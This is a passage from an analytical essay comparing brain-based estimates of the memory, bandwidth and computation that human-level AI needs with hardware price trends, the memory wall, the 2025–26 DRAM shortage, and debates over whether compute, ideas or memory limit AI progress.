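| 10 gigabytes | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | Arithmetic |

With 10 gigabytes, one card could run the model at about 83% of human speed. Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, and puts the probability that one card is enough at 75%.

Reading the whole memory once a second may not be often enough. At 100 readings per second, a 10-gigabyte memory needs one card to supply the bandwidth and a 100-gigabyte memory needs ten, which makes bandwidth the binding requirement for the larger memory. Byrnes thinks the brain consults much less than its whole memory at any moment. His evidence is that people need reminders. Someone looking at a painting may not think of a similar drawing from school until a friend mentions it, which would be odd if the brain checked every memory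 several times a second.

The small numbers also depend on reusing data. To do 10^14 operations per second while reading 10 gigabytes 100 times per second, the program must use each byte it fetches for 100 operations. If it had to fetch a new byte for every operation, it would need the bandwidth of 100 cards, even though its 10 gigabytes of data fit in less than half the memory of one.

### Whether compact storage costs computation

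Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether a machine can use less memory without needing more computation. Cannell accepts that the information in a brain can probably be compressed to much less than 10^14 bytes, but he argues in comments on Byrnes's post that circuits that run efficiently are never compact.

Cannell's example is a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. The network is small, but it uses all its parameters to compute the colour of a single point. A tree-shaped index of the scene takes more memory, but a program can find a point in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the index's size. With a million entries, that is about 20 steps instead of a million operations. Cannell thinks the brain's language areas and a language model compute mostly the same thing, but the brain uses a large circuit that is mostly idle, while the model uses a small one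 that is fully active.

He also thinks Byrnes overestimates what a graphics card can do with brain-like connections. The RTX 4090 reaches its full speed only on dense tables of numbers, in which every entry takes part in the calculation. In any small region of the cortex, at most about a tenth of the possible connections exist. A dense table would therefore need 10^15 entries, mostly zeros, and Cannell assumes that the card processes all of them 100 times a second:

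10^15 entries × 100 per second = 10^17 operations per second

That much arithmetic needs about 1,200 cards instead of one. A sparse format can leave out the zeros, but it must record where the real connections are. If one in ten possible connections is real and each possible connection has a marker bit, every eight-bit synapse needs another ten bits, so the model takes up more than twice as much memory as the synapses alone.

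Byrnes answers by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If the brain spreads its knowledge over many synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 for similar work. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. He assumes that the brain uses 10^14 FLOP/s, so the tenth or so of the cortex that does comparable work would use 10^13 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. By this count GPT-3 is ten times as efficient as the brain. If the brain uses much less than 10^14 FLOP/s, the result might be different, but then a human-level machine would also need less computing power than Byrnes assumed.

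His figure for GPT-3 is too low. At two FLOP per parameter, processing a token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, and learning from it raises the total to about 10^12, so GPT-3's advantage is only about threefold. Cannell puts GPT-3 at about 8 × 10^11 FLOP and the brain's language areas at between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12, and considers the two equal within the uncertainty. Even equality would be evidence against the idea that the brain's extra synapses save it much computation, unless the brain does much more with each thought than GPT-3 does with each token.

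Cannell says the brain's advantage is in learning. He estimates that its language areas reach their abilities with about 100 times less data than GPT-3, because a larger network learns more from each example. A brain can grow synapses more easily than it can gain experience. Developers of language models have plenty of text but limited memory, so they train smaller models for longer. Byrnes considers the argument coherent but mostly wrong, because he attributes the brain's advantage to its learning algorithm rather than its size.

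Cannell also cites studies in which activity inside language models predicts recordings from people's brains. Byrnes doubts that this shows language models and brains work in the same way, because different algorithms can learn similar features from the same task. For example, even if the visual cortex were a convolutional network, it would still resemble a network without shared filters in many experiments.

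A sparse circuit might also help the brain by saving energy rather than operations. Byrnes thinks a machine has much less need to save energy. Even if it used a thousand times the brain's 20 watts, the electricity would cost about $2 an hour.

Experiments on artificial networks could test Cannell's principle. Researchers could compress a capable model to several sizes, hold its performance constant, and measure whether the number of operations rises as the memory shrinks. They would also need to test how well the compressed models learn from a few new examples, since a smaller model might keep all its knowledge but lose the ability to add to it. For the brain, the most useful evidence would be a measurement of how much information groups of synapses duplicate. If thousands of synapses held copies of one fact, that would support Byrnes's low estimate of the brain's memory, but it would not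 show how much computation the copies avoid.

### Trade-offs inside language models

Part of this evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which are sparse models that send each token to only some of their parameters. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues trained more than 280 models to find out when the design helps. One test compared a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with models divided into two or four experts. All had 1.1 billion parameters in total and the same training compute.

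The models with experts predicted text better than the dense one while using 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token, so they could be trained on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as much text with the same compute. In this comparison, the need for training data rose, but computation per token fell while total memory for parameters stayed the same, which counts against the strongest version of Cannell's claim.

The design can save more with more memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their experiments to derive a formula for the best number of experts on given hardware. The table shows its predictions for an RTX 4090 (24 gigabytes of memory), an H100 (80) and a machine with eight H100s (640).

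| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A model with one expert is dense, meaning it uses every parameter on every token. This is the better design when a developer has a lot of training compute but only one gaming card to run the model on, because memory is scarce. When memory is plentiful, it is better to store more parameters and use a small share of them for each token. This fits Cannell's account of why brains and language models differ. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

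Other work suggests the pattern continues at larger sizes. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds from 446 experiments that the best share of parameters to use for each token falls as models grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites tests beyond 50 billion parameters in which mixture-of-experts models matched or beat dense ones while using similar or less computation per token.

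Lower numerical precision saves memory and bandwidth but requires a few extra parameters. Based on the capacities Morris and colleagues measured in 2025, storing the same information at 16 bits instead of 32 takes about 9% more parameters, and so about 9% more arithmetic, but 45% less memory. Reducing precision too far makes the trade worse. Based on Allen-Zhu and Li's results, a model rounded from 8 bits to 4 would need nearly three times as many parameters to hold the same information and would take up about 40% more memory.

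Serving many users in one batch reduces the bandwidth needed for each token but takes more memory for caches. At 16 bits per parameter, a dense model does about one operation per byte read for each text in the batch. An RTX 4090 therefore needs about 83 texts at once to keep its arithmetic hardware busy, ignoring the time spent reading the caches. For the 1.1-billion-parameter dense model of 2025, a batch of that size would raise the limit from about 450 tokens per second to 38,000.

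Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. With four experts, a batch of 83 texts gives each expert only about 21 tokens, so the card needs roughly 330 texts to use the experts fully. The models that Ludziejewski and colleagues tested have smaller caches, which partly offset this by leaving room for more texts.

A developer can also use a smaller model and let it reason for longer before it answers. In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky considered whether a system could do science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule it out but would have found it very surprising. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, which is somewhat like having many shallow thoughts, although the training may also make each step deeper.

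Longer reasoning reduces the memory needed for parameters but increases computation, cache size and waiting time. If the 1.1-billion-parameter dense model generates 16,000 tokens of reasoning on an RTX 4090, the arithmetic takes about 0.4 seconds, but reading the parameters once per token takes about 35 seconds in total, not counting the cache. For a single user, replacing a large model with a small one that reasons for longer therefore makes memory bandwidth the limiting requirement. The four-expert version uses 61% fewer FLOP per token, so it could generate about 2.6 times as many tokens with the same arithmetic.

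## Hardware trends set against each requirement

The number of cards a design needs determines its price today. Forecasters have usually wanted to know when a given budget will buy enough hardware, and they have estimated that date by comparing a requirement with the past growth of hardware. The same formula works for speed, memory and bandwidth, but these have grown at very different rates, so the date when a budget will buy enough arithmetic is a poor guide to when it will buy enough memory.

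### From a requirement to a date

Suppose a machine needs an amount H of some resource, a given budget buys an amount C today, and the amount it buys grows tenfold every D years. Then

years to wait = D × log10(H ÷ C)

A negative answer means the budget was already enough some years ago. D is about 3.3 times the doubling time.

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, a tenfold error in the requirement moves it by only a few years. If H is too low by a factor of k, the date is too early by D × log10 k years. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, so a tenfold error shifts a memory date by about five years. For processing, they put the time for tenfold growth at 3.7 to 6.4 years. At those rates, the dates for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, are 15 to 26 years apart. A budget a thousand times larger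 brings the date forward by 3 × D years.

An error in D affects the estimate more, because it scales the whole wait. Six orders of magnitude take 22 years if D is 3.7 years and 38 years if D is 6.4 years. The formula also assumes that past growth continues, which is a less safe assumption over longer waits.

### The $1,000 machine

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do the work of one person, so he asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. Computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months. At that pace, he wrote, suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

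In the price data that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, a dollar bought about 1 MIPS in 2007, so a $1,000 machine had a hundred-thousandth of the computing power Moravec estimated was necessary. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, so the date depends heavily on the doubling time. It is 2024 if performance per dollar doubles every 12 months, 2032 if every 18 months and 2040 if every two years.

For arithmetic, Moravec's date was about right. The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, and its speed of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s is 83% of his figure. But a graphics card reaches that speed only when it can do the same operation on many numbers at once. Moravec distinguished special-purpose from general-purpose speed, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general-purpose work.

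He was far off on memory. His machine also needed 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM (computers' standard working memory) cost an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. At that price, 100 terabytes cost $1.5 million. Memory was unusually expensive in 2026, but even a year earlier the same amount would have cost about $340,000.

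Kurzweil's 1999 estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, was 200 times Moravec's. He still expected personal computers to reach it by about 2020, because he assumed their speed would double every year. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, is about 240 times too slow. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a trend to Kurzweil's own historical data and found a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, or a doubling every two years. At that rate, the increase he expected in 21 years would take 42. With yearly doubling, using Moravec's requirement instead would have made his date less than eight years earlier.

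### Separate dates for memory and processing

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough memory and enough processing power for each level of detail in a brain emulation. They gave two dates for processing power, one based on the prices of ordinary computers and the other on the faster growth of supercomputers.

| Level | What the model includes | Memory | Processing (ordinary computers) | Processing (supercomputers) |
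|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Groups of neurons | 2008 or earlier | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes and synapses | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Ion channels and compartments | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Metabolism | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Protein complexes | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Locations of the complexes | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

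The supercomputer dates are about seven years too early under the assumptions used to calculate them. They start from a machine that did 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, which matches Roadrunner, then the world's fastest computer. But Sandberg and Bostrom themselves put Roadrunner's cost at about $100 million, so $1 million bought only about 10^13 FLOP/s. At 3.7 years per tenfold improvement, correcting this hundredfold error adds 7.4 years to every date in the column.

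Supercomputer prices also fell more slowly than the forecast assumed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer of the 2020s, which gives 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars. That is about 280 times Roadrunner's figure, or a tenfold gain every 6.5 years, almost exactly the rate Sandberg and Bostrom found for ordinary computers. Their cautious forecast, which implies that a $1 billion project could afford level 4's 10^18 FLOP/s in 2023, has therefore been fairly accurate. El Capitan passed that speed a year later for less money.

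AI chips did even better, at lower precision. In 2023, a $349,000 server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips could run at 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Per dollar, that is 46 times the cautious forecast for that year, though supercomputer rankings measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

The dates forecast for memory were much too early. They imply that $1 million bought about 45 terabytes in 2008 and would buy about 150,000 terabytes by 2025. At the average price in the third quarter of 2025, $1 million bought about 300 terabytes, one five-hundredth of the forecast. Without adjusting for inflation, memory per dollar had taken about 20 years to grow tenfold, instead of the 4.8 years the forecast implied.

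These errors reversed the order in which the requirements become affordable. On the cautious forecast, memory for a level 4 emulation would become affordable 23 years before the processing power. xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s can in theory do over 10^20 FLOP/s, a hundred times what level 4 needs. Its chips together hold 8,000 terabytes, exactly what level 4 needs, with no room for anything else. A builder could add cheaper memory outside the chips, but the processors would take longer to access it.

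### Hardware at the price of a human worker

Moravec's $1,000 and Sandberg and Bostrom's $1 million are arbitrary budgets. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) based its budget on a person's wage instead. Hardware that runs for three years matches a wage of $100 an hour if it costs $2.6 million. AI Impacts put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, based on its estimate of the brain's communication, so hardware at that price must deliver between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, and that figure was growing by 16% to 78% a year.

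Putting the extremes into the formula gives arrival dates for human-level hardware from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it, both at the slow growth rate. At 78% a year, the longest wait shrinks to about 10 years. AI Impacts did a similar calculation with probability distributions and gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

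The H100 server of 2023 delivered 4.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. This is 11 times the low requirement and about a third of the high one, so hardware has crossed much of the range, as AI Impacts expected. The comparison covers only arithmetic, not whether the same money buys enough memory.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a much more pessimistic forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, five or six orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's median. Three of those orders of magnitude come from the large neural network that Beniaguev's team needed to imitate one neuron. Two more come from their view that a neuron computes all the time, about 100 times a second, not only when it fires.

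At these figures, one artificial worker needs between 100,000 and a million H100s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that each rents for $2.50 an hour, so the worker would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Electricity alone for a million H100s would cost about $100,000 an hour. Arithmetic per dollar had grown about 27% a year between the last two generations of NVIDIA chips, close to the 26% that Epoch AI found for 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes nearly ten years and a 100,000-fold gain takes 48 years.

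With growth this slow, an error in the requirement produces a much larger error in the wait calculated from the formula. If Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a single H100 already provides enough computation at a tenth of the target price, and there is no wait. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that AI might need far less computation than the brain performs. They guessed an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computation in either direction, and arrived at a 16% chance of reaching $25 an hour by 2043.

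Their overall forecast of 0.4% is the product of ten probabilities, only one of which is for hardware cost. The others include a 60% chance that researchers invent the algorithms, a 40% chance that AI can learn faster than people do, and a 70% chance that wars don't derail progress. If affordable hardware were certain, the product would still be only 2.5%.

### The memory wall

All these forecasts required a growth rate, and the right rate depends on the resource. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how fast server hardware had improved over 20 years. The table adds the trend in memory latency from Sandberg and Bostrom, whose data end in 2008.

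| Resource | Growth in two years | Growth in 20 years | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0 times | 59,000 times | 4.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 110 times | 9.8 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 29 times | 13.7 |
| Memory latency | 1.3 times | 11 times | 18.9 |

The right-hand column gives D in the formula. If a forecaster underestimates the amount of arithmetic the brain does by a factor of ten, the forecast will be four years too early. Underestimating the traffic between processors by the same factor makes it nearly 14 years too early, unless the builder can avoid the extra traffic by arranging the data better.

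After 20 years of such growth, a processor can do about 540 times as many operations as before in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that once kept both the processor and the memory busy must now do about 540 times as many operations on each byte it fetches, or leave most of the arithmetic hardware idle.

William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. Gholami and colleagues retell their argument with a program that finds 80% of its data in a small, fast memory on the chip and must fetch the other 20%, or one item in five, from main memory. If a fetch takes longer than five clock cycles, main memory limits the program's speed, and a faster processor only waits longer.

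Gholami and colleagues also measured the effect on language models by running GPT-2 and BERT-Base on the same Intel processor. The two models have a similar design and need a similar amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it produces one token at a time, while BERT-Base reads a whole text at once.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has kept growing in recent chips, but more slowly. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold between NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 and its B200 about four years later, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. At the long-run rates, they would have grown ninefold and 2.6-fold over four years, so bandwidth has grown faster than its old trend. These chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor.

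Some designers avoid the memory wall by keeping all the data on the processor chip, which has much less room. Groq's chips read their on-chip memory at about 80 terabytes per second but hold only hundreds of megabytes each. Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, which holds tens of gigabytes and reads them at about 20 petabytes (20,000 terabytes) per second. The ten gigabytes that Byrnes first estimated for a person's knowledge would fit on one wafer, which could read all of it about two million times a second. A brain model of 100 terabytes would need thousands of wafers.

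### One megabyte per MIPS

Moravec's claim that computers keep about one byte of memory for every instruction per second held up reasonably well until the early 2000s. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. Its speed is about 42,400 times greater, but its memory is only 540 times larger. Dividing memory by speed gives the ratio for each machine:

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory (bytes) | Bytes per operation per second |
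|---|---|---|---|
| Macintosh (1984) | 5 × 10^5 | 1.25 × 10^5 | 0.25 |
| Earth Simulator (2004) | 4.1 × 10^13 | 10^13 | 0.24 |
| El Capitan (2024) | 1.74 × 10^18 | 5.4 × 10^15 | 0.003 |
| H100 chip (2023) | 10^15 | 8 × 10^10 | 0.00008 |

The H100's speed here is the rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it could sustain on real work. The Macintosh's operations are simple instructions and the H100's are low-precision arithmetic, but that difference can't explain a drop of more than three orders of magnitude.

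Moravec thought customers kept the ratio of memory to speed steady by spending each extra dollar on whichever would do more good. This works only while the two become cheaper at about the same rate. At the average memory price of late 2026, giving one H100 a byte for every operation per second would cost $15 million, about 350 times the chip's share of the price of its server, so few customers would do it. Moravec also noted exceptions, such as video processors, which had many MIPS for each megabyte. Today's AI chips developed from that kind of machine.

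He described the ratio as the time a computer needs to run once through its memory, but that description no longer holds either. The RTX 4090 could do one operation for every byte of its memory in 0.3 milliseconds, but reading those bytes takes 24 milliseconds.

A machine that matched Moravec's figures for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second and 10^14 bytes, would need a tenth of an H100's computing power but the memory of 1,250 H100s. This mismatch disappears if people store as little as Byrnes thinks. A machine with 10 gigabytes of memory that performed 10^14 operations per second would have 0.0001 bytes for each operation per second, almost the same ratio as an H100.

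### What has replaced Moore's law

Moore's law now accounts for only part of the growth in arithmetic speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the improvement from the A100 to the H100, which took about three years, into three factors. The H100 server has 1.5 times as many transistors, which switch about 1.4 times as fast and each do about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per clock tick. Together these make the server 3.2 times as fast. It also costs about 1.5 times as much, so a dollar buys 2.1 times the arithmetic but no more transistors.

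The number of transistors that fit on a square millimetre is growing more slowly too. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, raised this number by 74% to 88% with each of three successive manufacturing processes. For the next two, due in 2023 and 2025, it forecast gains of 30% and a little over 10%. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2022 that Moore's law had slowed from a tenfold gain every five years to a twofold gain.

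Specialised circuits and lower precision have made up much of the difference. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold gain in arithmetic speed. It only halves the bytes a program must store and move, so it helped arithmetic far more than memory. Developers can't repeat the switch many times, because numbers can shrink to 8 bits and then to 4, but not much further.

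The compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten cites. If a dollar buys 26% more arithmetic each year, as Epoch AI found for the period up to 2021, the remaining growth of about 2.9-fold a year must come from higher spending, longer runs, lower precision and better use of the chips. Spending can grow faster than technology for a while, but not for decades, so a forecast that extends the 3.6-fold rate far into the future assumes budgets that nobody could afford.

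### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in their forecast that memory would keep getting cheaper, but in late 2025 it began to get much more expensive. That October, the market-research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025).

The cause was demand from data centres. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) explains that cloud companies had moved from mainly training language models to running them for customers. For this they bought general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, so the shortage spread from specialised to ordinary memory. Prices were still rising in mid-2026, when TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 13–18% in one quarter.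 It expected smaller increases than before because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar. Shipments had grown only about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. The price of one common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 to $48. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports tenfold price increases for some products and says Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500.

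Memory supply will take years to catch up with demand. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that both manufacturers are investing more, but that increasingly complex production limits how quickly they can add capacity. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030 and has already sold all its DRAM through 2029.

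Both companies have a reason to predict a long shortage, since the prediction encourages customers to sign long contracts. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year agreements. But customers seem to believe the predictions. An analyst quoted in the Hindustan Times says contracts now run for up to five years and buyers pay 25–30% of the cost in advance. Counterpoint expects industry DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, it would grow 13-fold over the same two years.

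A 4.5-fold price rise reduces C in the formula, which pushes a date back by D × 0.65 years. That is three years at Sandberg and Bostrom's rate for memory, but 13 years at the slower rate of 2008 to 2025. Some of the delay may be temporary, because memory shortages have often been followed by gluts. The importance of the price rise for human-level AI depends on how much the brain stores. At the average price in the third quarter of 2026, Moravec's 100 terabytes would cost $1.5 million, Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes about $1,500, and his original 10 gigabytes about $150.

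## Which requirement forecasters have taken as the limit

Forecasters have disagreed since the 1970s about which requirement limits progress toward human-level AI. The answer affects their forecasts, since a rise in the price of memory, for example, delays human-level AI only if memory is the limit. Moravec thought the limit was computing power and McCarthy thought it was ideas, while AI Impacts and some chip engineers have pointed to data storage and movement. Each position rests on premises that can be partly tested against the history of AI.

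### Waiting for computing power

Moravec argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. If that is true, and if researchers find the right software soon after they have the hardware, human-level AI should follow shortly after affordable machines match the brain. His main evidence came from thirty years of computer vision.

| Speed (MIPS) | What a vision program can do |
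|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a white line or a white spot |
| 10 | Follow a complex grey patch, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row was an extrapolation. Existing programs could find objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A machine a thousand times faster would need about four seconds. In this case researchers had the software and lacked only a faster computer.

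Programs that read printed text followed a similar path. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. They recognised parts of letters with hand-designed detectors. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared when computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992, a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated the speech recognition program Sphinx II on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuits. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings and recognised speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words.

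Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress before 1990 to a lack of computing speed. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but laboratories used the savings to give more researchers their own machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the speed available to one program doubled every year.

In these examples, abilities and hardware improved together, but the methods changed as well. The later reading programs learned from data, while the earlier ones mostly did not. In speech recognition, the idea clearly came before the hardware, since researchers had used the same kind of statistical model in the 1970s. Convolutional networks also existed by the late 1980s, but they did not become the best way to recognise images until 2012, when the necessary hardware and data were available.

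The transformer is a counterexample. The larger of the two main models in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. In 2011, six years before the paper, the K computer could have done that much arithmetic in about 35 minutes. Few AI researchers could use a supercomputer, so Moravec might answer that the relevant hardware was the graphics cards they could afford. But eight good cards from 2011 would have taken about three weeks, which is slow but feasible.

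Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs, but search and learning, two general methods that could use more computation, eventually did much better. Sutton advised researchers to build in only the means of discovering complicated knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself.

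Sutton's lesson is about which ideas succeed as computers get faster, and doesn't imply that ideas are unnecessary. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, which fits the lesson well, but someone still had to invent the transformer.

### Models driven by effective compute

Some economic models express the compute view in equations. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the main driver is effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. The share of the economy's tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. That share starts to rise at some threshold, then grows in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at a higher level.

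Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, the share starts to rise at 10^30 FLOP, and full automation takes 10^34. At 10^32, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, AI can do half of the remaining 90%, or 55% in total. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount one worker needs. A model trained with too little compute for a task can sometimes do it by using more computation each time it runs, up to a limit.

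*GATE* credits Moravec and Cotra with inspiring this approach, but it combines hardware and algorithmic progress into "effective compute", so a tenfold improvement in algorithms counts the same as ten times as many chips. The model assumes that enough effective compute will automate every task, so it can't represent the possibility that some tasks require a new idea that no amount of computation can replace. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply of data, reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, and ignores that the value of an algorithmic improvement can depend on scale.

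*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes the record of compute-based forecasts as surprisingly good. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Moravec was less consistent, predicting 2010 in a 1988 book and 2040 in one published about ten years later.

A forecast that gets the date right is also weak evidence that compute was the limit, because errors can cancel out. Kurzweil overestimated both the compute required and how fast hardware would improve, and these errors partly offset each other. A forecast based on hardware could still have been right if ideas had arrived at a steady pace for reasons unrelated to hardware.

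### Waiting for ideas

If 1970s computers were fast enough, as McCarthy claimed, then missing theory accounts for the whole delay. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, also blamed research, complaining in 2003 that AI had been stuck since the 1970s because most researchers had stopped working on how to give machines common sense.

Cannell made a similar claim about much later hardware. He argued that if researchers understood what is still unknown about the brain, about 1,000 graphics processors of 2021 could train a brain-sized model in roughly a month, for about $1 million. The processors would run 1,000 copies of the model at about human speed, and the copies would learn together, gaining 83 years of experience in total. On this view, the hardware has been affordable for years, and the date of human-level AI depends on when researchers learn enough about the brain.

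Cannell nevertheless expects the missing knowledge to come from deep learning, which he regards as successful reverse-engineering of the brain. Byrnes instead predicts, in his 2025 *Foom & Doom* posts, that researchers will discover a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that will need far less compute than language models. His main reason is that people invented language, science and technology without a more advanced civilisation's writings to learn from. He doubts that language models could do the same, because they get their abilities by imitating what people have already written.

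Researchers who expect known methods to be enough reply that such predictions have repeatedly been wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that deep learning has overcome one supposed limitation after another in the past ten years. He still finds two limits plausible: models learn inefficiently from data, and they don't keep learning while they work.

Recent progress in reasoning doesn't settle the argument. Epoch AI found that scores on three measures of ability were rising two to three times as fast for models that reason at length before answering as for other models, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. The faster trend began when, within a few months, developers used more computation to run models, trained them more by trial and error, and taught them to write out their reasoning. These were mostly existing techniques on a larger scale, which supports Sutton.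 But it took years of research to make them work together, so the result also fits the view that algorithms are the limit.

Byrnes's prediction is hard to test before his algorithm exists. Progress by language models counts against it only if they gain the abilities he thinks they lack. The clearest test would be whether a model can enter an unfamiliar field with no textbook, work in it for months, and become an expert through its own experience.

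### Waiting for memory and bandwidth

AI Impacts and Gholami et al. thought that moving data, rather than arithmetic, often limits large computers. The argument holds only if memory or data movement is the scarcest resource and people can't cheaply buy more of it or design systems that need less.

A recent language model supports the first premise. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in 2025. It has about 10^12 parameters, stored in 8 bits each, and uses 3.2 × 10^10 of them for each token. An H100 chip can sustain about 10^15 FLOP/s, read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second and hold 80 gigabytes. To write 50 tokens per second for one user, the model needs:

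- Arithmetic: 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 = 0.003 chips
- Memory bandwidth: 1.6 × 10^12 bytes/s ÷ 3.35 × 10^12 = 0.5 chips
- Memory capacity: 10^12 bytes ÷ 8 × 10^10 = 12.5 chips

Many users can share one copy of the model, so the conclusion that memory capacity is the binding requirement by a factor of 25, and that arithmetic hardly matters, rests on a false premise. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for the model and many users' caches. They cost $40 an hour at the $2.50 per chip that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. They can read the whole model slightly more than 50 times per second, and each reading can produce a token for every user. If 50 people share the machines, each pays 80 cents an hour, a small fraction of the $25 wage in their forecast.

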